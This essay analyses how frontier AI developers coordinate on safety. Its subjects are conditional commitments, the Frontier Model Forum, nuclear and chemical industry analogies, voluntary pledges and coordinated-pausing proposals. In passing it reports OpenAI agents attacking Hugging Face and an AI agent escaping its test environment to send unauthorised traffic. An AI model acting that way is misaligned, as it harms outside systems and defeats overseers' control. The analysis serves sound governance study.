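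Whether Anthropic's promises take effect depends heavily on the baseline used to measure progress. The Straits Times reported in November that METR had found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. But under a change Anthropic made in July, AI help does not count if it only offsets a slowdown from other causes. Progress has to be twice as fast as Anthropic would otherwise expect, and twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. METR's finding alone therefore would not trigger the promises. Anthropic admits that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

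If Anthropic is well ahead, its promise to delay lasts only as long as its lead, which is also the longest that willing developers can pause before a holdout catches up. Anthropic would be free to resume when the race became close.

The commitments don't cover the situation that looks most like a race, in which several developers are about to build highly capable models and at least one lacks strong safety measures. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a delay in that case, but it doesn't promise one. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Still, one competitor without strong safety measures is enough to release Anthropic from its duty to match the competitors that have them.

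Anthropic may still go ahead in such a case, but it must follow a stricter procedure, which makes racing harder to do quietly. When its argument depends heavily on the risks that other developers' systems pose anyway, the decision must be approved by both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management that helps choose its directors. If industry-wide risk is high, Anthropic must also report how its safeguards compare with those of competitors and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

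### Clauses that allow weaker safeguards

Other conditional clauses start from restraint and say when a developer may relax it. In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, the trigger is the release of a high-risk system by another frontier developer "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI then says "we may adjust our requirements", but only after meeting four conditions:

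- It has rigorously confirmed that the risk landscape has changed.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It judges that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* described it as allowing changes only if overall risk does not increase. OpenAI's wording is less strict, since "meaningfully" leaves room for small increases. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a board committee provides oversight, but the company does not require outside consent.

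There is a reasonable case for such a clause. Once a rival's unprotected model is available, strict safeguards at OpenAI mostly inconvenience honest users, because anyone OpenAI's model refuses to help, whether a biologist or a terrorist, would switch to the rival's.

Developers could repeatedly weaken their safeguards in response to one another. Suppose three developers have safeguards that score 8 out of 10, and a fourth releases an equally capable model with safeguards that score 3. Under a clause like OpenAI's, each of the three could lower its safeguards to 4. If a fifth developer then released a model with safeguards that score 1, the three could go down to 2. They would always remain more protective than the worst developer. The requirement not to meaningfully increase overall risk would restrain them less at each step, because attackers would already have more alternatives.

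In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind warned that whether it adopted its protocols might depend on whether other organisations in the field adopted similar ones. Meta's framework, published the same month, tied its strictest measures, including a halt to development, to models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model that gives attackers no more help than a rival's model already does would not meet this definition, so a rival's careless release could free Meta from having to halt, even if Meta's own model had not changed.

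OpenAI may soon replace its clause. In August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, the company said it was preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### What twelve frameworks promised about stopping

A clause that depends on rivals matters less if the developer never made a firm promise to stop. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scores the frameworks of twelve companies, based on their text, against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each of the 780 scores comes with supporting quotations, reasons and suggestions for improvement.

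Stelling and colleagues hold that a developer should say in advance what measured level of protection each measured level of danger requires, and should commit to pausing development or deployment if it cannot provide that protection. Most of the twelve companies instead used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as a pause, and often left unclear who had the final say. Several also measured risk relative to competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could let the whole industry weaken its standards.

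Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them, which makes it hard to say when a duty to halt would begin. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, so most of the companies had no such executive with documented authority to call for a halt.

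These scores are low partly because the benchmark is demanding. The assessors belong to SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, and their paper shares at least one author with the earlier paper that the benchmark comes from. However, a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, which means that much of the shortfall is not due to impossible standards. The scores also cover what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training in the autumn of 2026, and neither company said that a rival's conduct had triggered the decision.

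Anthropic has since replaced the framework that earned the highest score, 34%, so that score does not cover the new framework's three conditions about competitors. OpenAI's planned revision would make its score out of date as well.

Vague wording has legal consequences now that laws refer to these frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A court could more easily identify a broken promise if a company had committed to pausing at a measured threshold than if it had only promised to "consider" a pause. The law may therefore encourage companies to comply with their frameworks but discourage them from making firm commitments in them.

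### Conditions that wait for each other

Conditional commitments can be circular. If Anthropic promised to pause once OpenAI paused, and OpenAI promised to pause once Anthropic paused, both could keep racing indefinitely without breaking their promises. They could also pause together, but neither promise requires it. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both made commitments that depend on the care other developers take. These could have the same problem, with each company waiting for proof that the other has adopted a protection before adopting it itself.

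The developers can stop waiting for each other by signing at the same time, or one of them can take a first step unconditionally, as A does in the original example. Anthropic took such a step when it admitted embedded evaluators, and OpenAI quickly pledged to match it. A first step that requires little sacrifice is easier to take, but rivals can infer less from it about whether the developer would make a larger sacrifice.

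If developers are already holding back, none of them has to move first. Suppose again that A needs one other developer, and that a government-ordered pause of all six has just expired. F resumes at once, and E follows because it no longer has five companions. The other four keep holding back. If the six had started from a race, they would all still be racing, even with the same attitudes. Promising to hold back until rivals race can therefore sustain a slowdown, even among developers who could never have started one by promising to hold back once rivals did.

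Restraint that depends on others can unravel. Suppose six developers are all holding back, and that they need at least 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 others to do the same. If the developer that needs five others leaves, the rest stay. But if the one that needs one other leaves, the developer that needs five has only four and leaves too. The developers that need four, three and two then leave in turn, until only one still holds back. A contract could prevent this by binding its members for a fixed period, which would give them time to persuade the first developer that left to return.

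### Who has the benefit of the doubt

Even a well-chosen condition is useless if nobody can tell whether it holds. Anthropic concedes that, for its own commitments, in many cases it "will not have enough information to determine that the relevant scenario applies", and it intends to use its best judgement.

The difficulty is worse because the commitment requires evidence about every relevant competitor. Suppose there are five competitors, all careful, and Anthropic can get strong evidence of this from each with probability 0.9, independently. It would then have strong evidence on all five only 0.9^5 ≈ 59% of the time. If the probability is 0.7 for each, the figure falls to 17%, so the commitment would usually fail to bind Anthropic even though every competitor was careful. If evidence about any four were enough, the figures would rise to 92% and 53%, but Anthropic might then have to slow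 down while a careless competitor raced ahead.

The wording also determines what each developer must do when the evidence is uncertain. When it is in the lead, Anthropic promises to delay only if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, so it can continue if it is unsure. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed before it lowers its safeguards, which means they stay in place until it has done so. OpenAI's clause therefore handles uncertainty more cautiously, although it is the one that lets a developer lower its safeguards.

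Anthropic could reverse the burden of proof by promising to delay unless it had clear evidence that a competitor was close. It would then risk losing its lead to a rival that hid its progress, which is plausible when developers keep their best models unreleased for months. Better evidence would reduce this risk without changing who bears the burden. According to Anthropic's policy, its commitments are more useful if other developers also invest in showing that they are safe. Anthropic's own risk reports and embedded evaluators provide some of this evidence.

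OpenAI says it will publish its perplexity results, a measure of capability, over time even though they are commercially sensitive, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. If other developers did the same on a common test, developers could use a score in their promises instead of a phrase such as "highly capable". The score would still not show how good a developer's safeguards were, and each developer would be reporting on itself.

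### The case against an unconditional promise

Anthropic defends its conditions mainly by arguing that a careful developer that stops alone may make the world less safe. Developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier and to influence policy. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not arisen yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

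This defence is strongest where the most advanced system creates most of the risk, and weakest for accidents that each developer causes by itself. It also depends on equating a pause with an exit, although a developer that stops training larger models can still study and sell the ones it has, and would lose its influence gradually over months or years. An unconditional promise to pause for three months would set a developer back much less than an open-ended one.

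A second defence is that a company under pressure would break an unconditional promise, so it is more honest not to make one. Anthropic's history gives this some support. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who had pushed for the change, points out that the earlier policy already said Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post accepts that Anthropic still gave the impression that it had bound itself to pause alone, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. A critic replying on the forum LessWrong says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

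Revising the promise also did harm beyond Anthropic. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think the company broke its word, and that some now consider every laboratory's safety commitments worthless. They ask why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, prefer honesty about a company's constraints to promises it will not keep, but they worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

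In an assurance game, a promise to slow down if rivals do is more credible than an unconditional promise to slow down. Each developer wants to slow down if its rivals do, so keeping the conditional promise is in its interest. An unconditional promise would also require it to slow down when its rivals don't, which is against its interest and is when the pressure to continue is greatest. Rivals who understand this will believe the conditional promise more readily, and that belief makes them willing to slow down too.

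But this advantage disappears if the developer can rewrite the condition. Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company doesn't have to publish the new version until the day it takes effect. A rival that slowed down because Anthropic had promised to match it could get no warning before the promise was withdrawn. A notice period as long as a training run would make the promise much easier to rely on, and Anthropic could adopt one without anyone else's consent.

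OpenAI has recently made one commitment that does not depend on what its rivals do. In their November essay, Altman and Brockman say the company would choose not to build superintelligence if the only way to build it were to surrender human control. They ask every frontier developer to be willing to make the same commitment. OpenAI's commitment depends on its own judgement of whether people would remain in control, which it would make while competitors were close behind. This competition is also why Altman and Brockman want shared standards, so that a developer that decides to wait does not hand the lead to one that continues.

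## Industry bodies and signed pledges

A company can rewrite a safety promise it made alone, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Backing out should be harder if the company made the promise with its rivals or joined a body they run together. How much harder depends on what the company would lose by breaking its word or being outside that body.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. These six do not include xAI or any Chinese developer. The Forum is a non-profit in the same American tax category as trade associations and chambers of commerce. According to its *Our mission*, the Forum identifies good practice and supports standards, advances the science of AI safety and security, and helps companies, governments and researchers share information. It concentrates on severe dangers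 to the public, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks, and it does not lobby.

The Frontier Model Forum might need to criticise its member companies' conduct, but those companies' representatives make up its board and their fees pay for its staff and work. In *Our purpose* (2023), the founders promised an advisory board of people from varied backgrounds to help guide the Forum's strategy. A 2024 version of *Our mission* still promised one, but by September 2026 the page mentioned only the companies' own board.

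To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must develop or deploy frontier models, which the Forum defines as models that outperform every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Most estimates put the best Chinese developers four to nine months behind, so some of them would probably pass this test. According to the Forum's *Membership* page from 2024, an applicant must also acknowledge publicly that frontier models carry risks, publish its guidelines for assessing them, and show that its safety reviews can lead it to delay or suspend a model's deployment. It must support outside research and help fund the Forum for at least three years.

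### Who decides in the Forum

Public documents show only part of the Forum's voting rules. Siviq, a website that reproduces American tax filings, has the Forum's first return, for the year to June 2024. In it, the Forum reported that it had one class of voting members, that each member could appoint one director, and that no governance decisions needed the members' approval. A company that wanted to block something would therefore have had to act through its director. The Forum reported five voting directors, apparently one from each of the four founders plus the executive director.

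Neither the Forum's tax return nor its web pages on its mission and membership state how many directors must agree to a decision, or give any procedure for suspending or expelling a member. The Forum is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware law lets a majority of the directors at a meeting decide unless the corporation's own documents require more. If the Forum follows this default, no single company has a veto, but its bylaws could instead require unanimity. In response to a question on the tax return about whether its governing documents are available to the public, the Forum said that it had spent the year writing them, had put more about its governance on its website and planned to do more.

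This gap matters because Meta opposes a common pace of development, and under unanimity it could keep the Forum from working on one.

The Forum can ask applicants for evidence and members for fees, staff time and participation. Its published rules do not allow it to inspect members, delay releases or fine anyone. The condition about safety reviews requires only that a review *may* lead to a delay, so a company that overrode every warning from its reviewers could still argue that it met the condition.

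### The agreement to share warnings

The Forum's most concrete achievement is an agreement that all its members signed in March 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws in a model or its safeguards. They include jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and data poisoning (planting harmful examples in the data a model learns from).
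- **Threats** are attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it, including information about who is behind them and how they work.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop weapons, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

Sharing is voluntary, and the information stays among the members. Their experts and lawyers spent about a year defining what the companies could exchange and setting up legal protections. In its first year the Forum spent about $200,000 on legal fees, a fifth of its spending, which gives some idea of how much preparation even modest cooperation needs.

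In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged information covered by the agreement, including collections of jailbreaks, security flaws and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, which are questions that a legitimate researcher or an attacker might ask. It planned to try sharing information with frontier developers that are not members.

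The update shows that members use the channel, but it does not include the number of warnings, any example of an attack that a warning stopped, or whether some members only receive warnings. Keeping the content of warnings secret is reasonable, since a list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. A yearly count of warnings sent by each member would reveal much less, and would show whether any member was sending none.

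A voluntary agreement also lets each company decide when to warn the others. An AI agent that escapes its test environment and attacks other computers would fall within the third category. When OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised traffic in May 2026, the agreement allowed OpenAI to warn other members but did not require it to. The engineers did not yet understand what the traffic meant, so a duty to report serious incidents might not have helped either, unless it also covered unexplained incidents.

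Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already belong to the Forum, so their plan for a separate standards body suggests that they do not expect the Forum to test models or accredit auditors. One possible reason is that Meta has a say in the Forum. Another is that a body meant to exchange confidential warnings would have trouble also acting as an examiner.

### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear operators have had a much stronger body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), since 1979. They founded it within months of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March of that year. Joseph Rees describes its first years in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the operators' realisation that an accident at any one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them.

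The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) regularly sends a team that includes experienced staff from other operators to each plant. The team compares the plant with industry-wide standards, and INPO grades the plant. The grades are not public, but INPO has shown them once a year to a meeting of all the operators' chief executives. An executive with a badly run plant must therefore face peers whose businesses it endangers and who know enough about running a plant to reject excuses.

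INPO cannot close a plant or fine its owner, but other bodies can penalise operators that ignore its criticism. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, can order a plant to shut down. The operators' mutual insurer requires INPO membership and has considered INPO's grades when setting premiums. An operator must carry property insurance to keep its licence, so expulsion from INPO could threaten its right to run the plant.

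The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO depends on the regulator's support. INPO, the operators' own industry body, had privately criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then wrote a severe letter to the head of the company that ran the plant, and the company's chairman and president both left in 1988. After the shutdown, INPO could demand a change of leadership, which regulators are often reluctant to do.

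The operators also have a financial reason to watch one another. The Price-Anderson Act, a federal law, requires the owners of all the other reactors to contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. The maximum contribution is more than $100 million per reactor. AI developers have no such arrangement. Suppose six of them agreed that the developer at fault would pay the first $100 million of any damage and that all six would split the rest equally. An accident that did $1.3 billion of damage would then cost each of the other five $200 million, which would give them a strong reason to inspect one another's safeguards. But the developer at fault would pay only $300 million instead of $1.3 billion, so without inspections the arrangement could make accidents more likely.

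AI developers would find it hard to copy the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) for two reasons. In INPO's early years, most American utilities sold electricity in separate territories, so an operator lost no customers by teaching another how to run a reactor safely. AI developers compete for the same customers, and knowledge that makes a model safer can also make it more useful. Reactor operators also understood their technology well enough to agree on what a well-run plant looked like, while AI developers still disagree about how to measure whether a model is safe.

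American nuclear plants became safer and more reliable in the years after 1979, but the government also tightened its regulation over the same period. Nobody can tell how much of the improvement would have happened without INPO.

### A safety code without sanctions

The chemical industry tried self-regulation with much weaker enforcement. In December 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies started a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care the following year, and the main American trade association made it a condition of membership in 1988. Members had to adopt codes of practice on matters such as pollution, accident prevention and the transport of chemicals. In its first decade the American programme did not require outside audits, and the association was not known to have expelled any member for breaking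 the codes.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the programme worked. They used data on the toxic releases that thousands of American plants had to report to the government between 1987 and 1996, giving more weight to more harmful chemicals. They compared each plant's releases with what would be normal for a plant of its size in its branch of the industry. Emissions were falling across the industry, so without this comparison members would have appeared to improve even if the programme had no effect.

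King and Lenox found no evidence that Responsible Care had made its members improve faster, and members improved more slowly than non-members. They concluded that companies could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work, and that self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions.

Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the researchers could not measure. The study also did not compare the programme with a version that had sanctions, so it is stronger evidence that this code failed to speed up improvement than of why it failed. The association later required members to have outsiders certify their management systems, which suggests that it too saw a problem with leaving companies to check themselves.

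In two 2013 papers, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that participation raised pollution at members' plants by about 16% relative to comparable plants but substantially reduced industrial accidents. The difference makes sense if companies follow a code where it serves their own interests, because an explosion destroys a company's equipment and injures its workers, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours.

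If AI developers respond to a voluntary code in the same way, a rule setting a common pace of development would probably fare like the pollution rules, because most of its benefit would also go to outsiders.

### Pledges and what happens to those who break them

A signed pledge needs no board, staff or fees, so companies can agree on one quickly. The table compares three pledges that cover most of the leading developers.

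| Pledge | Main promise | If a company does not sign | If a signatory breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | To publish a framework with limits on severe risks | It has no duty under the pledge | It may face public criticism |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, July 2025 | To follow set measures for meeting the AI Act | It must still obey the Act and show how it does so | The European Commission can enforce the Act |
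| White House accord, September 2026 | To set up four layers of controls and audits | It has no duty under the pledge | The accord sets no penalty |

### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments at an international summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

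This promise is stronger than any in the White House accord, and companies from rival countries made it. But each company set its own thresholds, and no organisation was responsible for deciding whether a company had kept the promise.

The promise to publish had an effect. Only a few companies had safety frameworks before the summit, and by December 2025 Stelling and colleagues could score twelve. Eight signatories still had none in their assessment, ten months after the deadline. xAI published a draft in time for the Paris summit but missed its own deadline for the final version by about three months. All of these companies remained signatories.

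In the most public complaint about a breach, sixty British parliamentarians wrote an open letter in August 2025 accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments. The company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March but published detailed safety information only weeks later. Google said it was honouring its commitments, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

Anthropic's 2026 policy change also appears to conflict with the promise made in Seoul. The company now says it cannot commit to some safety measures alone, but the Seoul promise to stop did not depend on what competitors did. Anthropic could reply that it had always been free to revise its thresholds, but if so, the promise never restricted the company very much.

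The commitments have had more influence through legislation. Once companies had published frameworks, lawmakers could require large developers to have one and penalise those that did not follow theirs, as California did in 2025. Pledges without sanctions can therefore make enforceable laws easier to pass, but companies that expect this have a reason to promise less.

### Meta and the European code

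The EU's AI Act sets duties for all providers of general-purpose AI models on the European market, with additional duties for models that pose systemic risk. Models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations are presumed to pose such a risk. Because these duties are broad, independent experts wrote a code of practice that explains how to meet them. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety and security chapter, developers of the most capable models are expected to assess severe risks, bring in outside evaluators and report serious incidents.

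OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused in July 2025, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. This objection is serious because the code is voluntary but backed by a regulator. If it goes beyond what the legislature required, companies come under pressure to accept duties that no elected body imposed. Meta was not the only critic, since more than forty large European businesses had called for a delay to parts of the Act.

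The code went ahead despite Meta's refusal to sign, and Meta must still comply with the law. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply, while Meta has to show it another way. The Commission warned that companies outside the code could expect more requests for information. It also promised that, during the first year, it would treat signatories still implementing the code as acting in good faith. The Act allows the Commission to consider commitments under the code when setting fines.

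The maximum fine for a provider of a general-purpose model is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, so it could face a fine of up to about $6 billion whether or not it signed. Ignoring the Act would have to save Meta a very large amount to justify that risk. However, the Commission has had the power to impose these fines only since August 2026, and it remains uncertain whether it would fine a large American company.

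Under the European arrangement, a company that dislikes the code can propose its own method of assessing risk, which may be better, but it must still assess the risk. A holdout therefore weakens the arrangement much less than it would weaken a pledge backed only by signatures.

### The White House accord

The signatories of the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence agreed that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to the text quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. This is close to Zuckerberg's view that each laboratory can make its AI safe without the others. According to Stan's report, Zuckerberg drafted the accord. Amodei also signed it, although he thinks self-regulation is not enough.

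Each company promised four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
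3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the other layers and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

The first layer covers the kind of failure that led to the attack on Hugging Face. The other three are meant to catch a company that has good written controls but does not apply them. None of the four requires a company to publish its audits or hold back a model that fails one.

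The accord also leaves the company in charge of its own examination. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* notes that the accord does not settle who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. A company could therefore hire an auditor with low standards and replace one that proved too strict. INPO's inspectors, by contrast, work for the whole industry and judge every plant by the same standards, so everyone can interpret a bad grade the same way.

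The companies could fix some of this themselves, because they also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns. It also notes that the accord refers to every company that trains or deploys frontier models, although far more companies deploy models than train them. Only six companies signed, and the heads of the chip designer AMD and the software company Palantir were among those who attended the White House meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

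### The first deadlines

The deadlines for hiring an auditor (31 December 2026) and setting minimum standards (31 January 2027) come from a 3 December meeting between the signatories and members of Trump's AI task force. According to the White House's statement, quoted by CNA, each company is also to have its internal team by 31 December and to announce how it will implement its internal controls. By 31 January it "will aim" to have the board committee meet to review its compliance.

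The auditors are due a month before the standards, so at first they may have little to audit against. They could use the month to help write the standards, but they would then be judging their own work. The White House calls the standards "minimum internal standards", which leaves open whether all six companies will share one minimum or each will write its own.

The deadlines still make the accord easier to check than it was in September. In January, journalists and legislators can ask each company who its auditor is and whether its committee has met. A company that can't answer will have missed a deadline it accepted in front of its competitors and the government.

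Trump called the accord "morally binding", and existing law may also give it some legal force. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation into possible unfair or deceptive practices at several leading AI companies. The FTC has treated breaking privacy promises as deceiving consumers. It could make the same case against a company that advertised its compliance with the accord but had no working controls. It would have more trouble acting against a company that hired a lenient auditor, because the accord allows that.

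The signatories and part of the administration disagree about the accord's purpose. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. The accord's text supports both readings, since it includes a statement that turning the four layers into law may make sense "over time" and a promise by the companies to implement them whether or not the law requires it.

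A voluntary accord could prepare for a law by showing that its requirements are practical. Crowell & Moring point out that the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, contains many of the same principles. An accord could also make legislation seem less urgent. President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies in 2023, and three years later Congress was still considering a bill. The delay is weak evidence that the commitments slowed legislation, because Congress has also been slow to regulate technology companies that made no promises.

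### Where influence comes from

INPO and the European code have the most influence over reluctant companies because each is connected to organizations with authority over those companies. INPO does not need the power to close a plant if a regulator can close it and an insurer can refuse to cover it. The experts who wrote the European code have no power over Meta, but the Commission does. Responsible Care and the Seoul commitments had no such connection, and companies that fell short remained members or signatories.

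The size of the possible loss matters as much as its source. Suppose a company would save $200 million by breaking a promise and has a 25% chance of getting caught. If it considers only money, it will keep the promise only if getting caught would cost more than $800 million. A large European fine could exceed that. Expulsion from the Frontier Model Forum almost certainly would not, since a former member would lose some reputation and access to warnings but could keep selling its models. If better inspections raised the chance of getting caught to 80%, a loss of just over $250 million would be enough.

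Peer inspection could prompt improvements before a plant had broken any rule, which a fine cannot do. Staff from the other operators could recognise that a plant was badly run, and their executives could demand changes in private. An AI company's own auditor could notice the same kind of problem but would report it only to that company. If the six signatories showed one another their auditors' findings, each would have reason to worry about having the worst results. They would first have to find a way to share the findings without revealing commercial secrets or breaking antitrust law.

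The Forum's members share warnings even though there is no known penalty for withholding them, probably because each member also receives warnings from the others. A member asked to delay a valuable model would get no similar benefit in return.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are planning a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation, but federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to it, so expulsion can put a firm out of business. No such law would require AI developers to join the planned body. Its founders could try to make membership valuable in other ways, for example by persuading insurers or large customers to insist on the body's approval.

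The more valuable AI developers make membership in an industry body, the more they could harm a competitor by keeping it out. Brokers have some protection from FINRA, the industry body that oversees them, because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and hears appeals from firms it punishes. An AI standards body without government oversight would need an independent board and an appeals process before a smaller developer had much reason to trust it.

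## From a dangerous finding to a joint response

A developer that receives a warning from a rival still has to decide what to do about it. An escalation procedure sets the order of steps from one party's warning to a decision by the group or a government. For AI developers, a complete procedure would have six steps:

1. Someone notices that a model has a dangerous ability or has done something dangerous.
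2. The developer decides whether to stop the work.
3. It warns rival developers.
4. It tells a government.
5. The developers together, or a government, decide whether others should stop too.
6. Someone decides when the work can resume.

The order can vary, since a developer may tell a government before it tells its rivals. But every later step depends on the developer first recognising the danger.

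### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief published on 12 May, separates three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing, usually voluntary exchange that helps everyone prevent incidents. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority of a particular event, usually because a law requires it. Incident response is the urgent work, led by the affected developer, of containing an incident and repairing the damage.

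A developer that tells rivals about a new way to trick models into ignoring their safeguards is sharing information. If the developer's AI agent damages a hospital's computers, notifying a regulator is incident reporting, and shutting down the agent is part of the response.

The Forum separates voluntary sharing from mandatory reporting for practical reasons. Companies will share less if what they share can trigger a legal duty to report, and a law that made them report every oddity would make the serious cases harder to find. The Forum therefore thinks voluntary sharing is usually better for near misses and early signals. It adds that requiring reports does not provide the staff to act on them, and that a deadline is too short if it assumes the developer already knows the cause.

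This approach lets the company with the most reason to keep the earliest warnings quiet decide whether to share them. The Forum's members would themselves have to report, so they benefit from a narrow reporting duty. A law could address the concern about deadlines by requiring a short notice first and the analysis later.

None of the three activities is a joint decision. Members of the Forum may use the information they receive for nine purposes, such as improving safeguards, tests and monitoring, but the list does not include pausing work. The Forum's arrangements help a company send a warning and respond to its own incidents, but they do not set out what the other members should do together.

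### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), made the first full proposal for that missing decision. Both worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or helping someone build a biological weapon.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it. The developer also pauses work on similar models, restricts access to those already in use and stops publishing related research.
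3. Other developers receive notice and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The first developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and makes it safer, while the others strengthen their own safeguards where necessary.
5. Work resumes only when the models reach a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the threshold that triggered the pause.

The third step exists because models built in similar ways are likely to develop similar abilities. If only the first developer paused, a rival might soon train a model with the same dangerous ability and release it.

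Alaga and Schuett leave open how dangerous a result must be to trigger a pause and how alike two models must be for both to stop. These are large gaps, because a developer that wanted to continue could argue that its model was different. Their scheme would also exclude some companies from the start, because participants would have to stop releasing open-weight frontier models, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them.

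The scheme comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who has power over the developers.

| Version | Who notifies the other developers | Who decides when to resume | What happens if a developer ignores the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The developer, by publishing its results | Each developer for itself | It may face public criticism |
| Pausing agreement | The developer | The members together | It owes a contractual penalty |
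| Mutual auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor may notice, and the developer may owe damages |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator, advised by the auditor | The regulator can investigate and fine it |

In the third version, all the developers hire the same outside organisation to test their models. Each contract lets this mutual auditor tell the other developers when a model fails. The developers promise to pause when the auditor reports a failure and to resume only with its permission.

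In the first two versions, the notice comes from the developer that would suffer most from sending it. A mutual auditor solves this problem. It also applies the same tests and thresholds to every developer, and it may reduce the antitrust risk because rivals do not have to discuss a pause with one another. Alaga and Schuett consider this version close to the best compromise between what would be good for society and what developers might accept. In the long run, they want a legal requirement.

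Developers may not want to give one auditor that much power. A pause could cost them billions of dollars, and Alaga and Schuett expect them to accept that risk only if they trust the auditor and if their main competitors also join. Letting each developer choose its own auditor would make joining easier. But if any auditor's finding could stop everyone, a developer that had fallen behind might welcome a failed test as a chance to catch up.

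### When one developer does not cooperate

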